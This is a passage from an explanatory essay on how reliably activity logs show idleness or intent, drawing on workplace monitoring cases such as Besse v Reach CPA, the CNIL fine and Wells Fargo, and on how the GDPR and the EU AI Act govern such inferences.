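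A pause in typing is stronger evidence of idleness in some jobs than in others. Suppose a clerk and a social worker are each idle for 10 percent of the day. The clerk types during 95 percent of her working time, while the social worker spends 40 percent of hers with patients and types for the rest. If neither types while idle, the clerk is idle for about 69 percent of the time she isn't typing, compared with 22 percent for the social worker. Software that counts all time without typing as idle would therefore misclassify most of the social worker's pauses, even though it would usually be right about the clerk's.

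An employer can often find other evidence. In January 2023, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case of Karlee Besse, an accountant who had claimed about 50 hours of work that her employer's tracking software didn't show. She said she had been working on paper. This was a reasonable explanation, but her employer, Reach CPA, could check it, because she would have had to print the documents and later enter the results into the firm's software. Reach said its records showed too little printing and no sign of the later entries. The tribunal accepted this and ordered her to repay the wages for those hours. Like the Dartmouth students, she faced consequences, but only after the tribunal had considered evidence against her explanation.

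In December 2024, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000. The company's software counted employees as inactive after a period without typing or mouse movement, which the company could set between 3 and 15 minutes. Employees who didn't justify or make up this time could lose pay. CNIL objected that they might have been in a meeting or on the phone, so the software couldn't reliably measure working time. A calendar or a list of calls would have explained many of the gaps, but the company relied on employees to account for them.

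Activity is unreliable evidence too, especially when people know it is being measured. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over claims that they had simulated keyboard activity to look as if they were working. Such faking makes keyboard activity weaker evidence of work, even for employees who don't do it.

None of these cases shows how often people draw wrong conclusions from logs. The Dartmouth case became known because many students faced severe penalties together and reporters took an interest. Someone who loses pay for a ten-minute phone call may never complain, or may not know why the pay is missing. Correct inferences rarely make the news, so even a complete collection of press reports wouldn't give an error rate. To estimate one, researchers would have to randomly sample employees or students, including people the software hadn't flagged, and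 establish by other means what each had been doing.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers conclusions about a person as well as the records used to reach them. In the Nowak case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data. A stored note that an employee was idle, or that a user wanted the cheapest hotel, therefore generally counts as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person.

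Article 5 of the regulation requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people a right to have errors corrected. A log may correctly record that a phone contacted Canvas at 10:14 while the conclusion that its owner was cheating is false. These rules work best for facts such as the time, because a wrong time is straightforward to correct. A wrong inference about purpose is harder to disprove, since the person's own account may be the only other evidence. Article 16 also lets people complete an incomplete record, for instance by adding a statement. An employee could add "on the phone to a client" beside a gap in the log, though the employer might still not believe it.

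Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that this protection is too weak. They proposed that anyone drawing high-risk inferences should first have to show why the data are relevant and the method is reliable. Such a rule would have required a test like Dartmouth's, with an untouched phone, before anyone faced a charge.

Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review, give their side and contest the decision. The rule clearly doesn't cover a restaurant suggestion, but it would probably cover software that cut someone's pay after fifteen minutes without logged activity,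 with no human involved.

A decision can fall under the rule on automated decisions even if a person signs off on it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency made an automated decision by producing a score of how likely someone was to repay a loan, if a lender drew strongly on that score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to an idleness score that an outside company supplies and a manager routinely follows. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure used to reach such a result. The Dartmouth students had asked for something similar, but the regulation didn't cover them.

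The EU's AI Act restricts inferring people's emotions more strictly than inferring their purposes. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes data about physical behaviour, such as typing. An employer may not use AI to infer from the rhythm of an employee's keystrokes that she is angry, but the ban does not cover inferring it from the words she typed.

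Assistants that look for signs that a user is struggling are harder to classify. Repeated undo commands are a record of what someone did in a program, while the speed and force of their keystrokes are closer to biometric data. The Act's example emotions include anger and embarrassment but not confusion, so it is unclear whether an assistant may use typing rhythm to detect that an employee is confused.

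The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers both emotions and intentions, but its ban mentions only emotions. Inferring an intention from typing rhythm is therefore not banned, though it can count as high-risk under the Act. Inferring a goal from button clicks generally involves no biometric data, but it can still be high-risk if the system is used to detect cheating in exams or evaluate workers' performance, which the Act lists separately. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, makers will have to state how accurate their systems are and design them so that people can oversee them.

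These duties may not apply to simple software. The Act excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, and a timer that marks someone idle after fifteen minutes is probably such a system. The GDPR has no such exception, so CNIL could fine the property company without deciding whether its software was AI.
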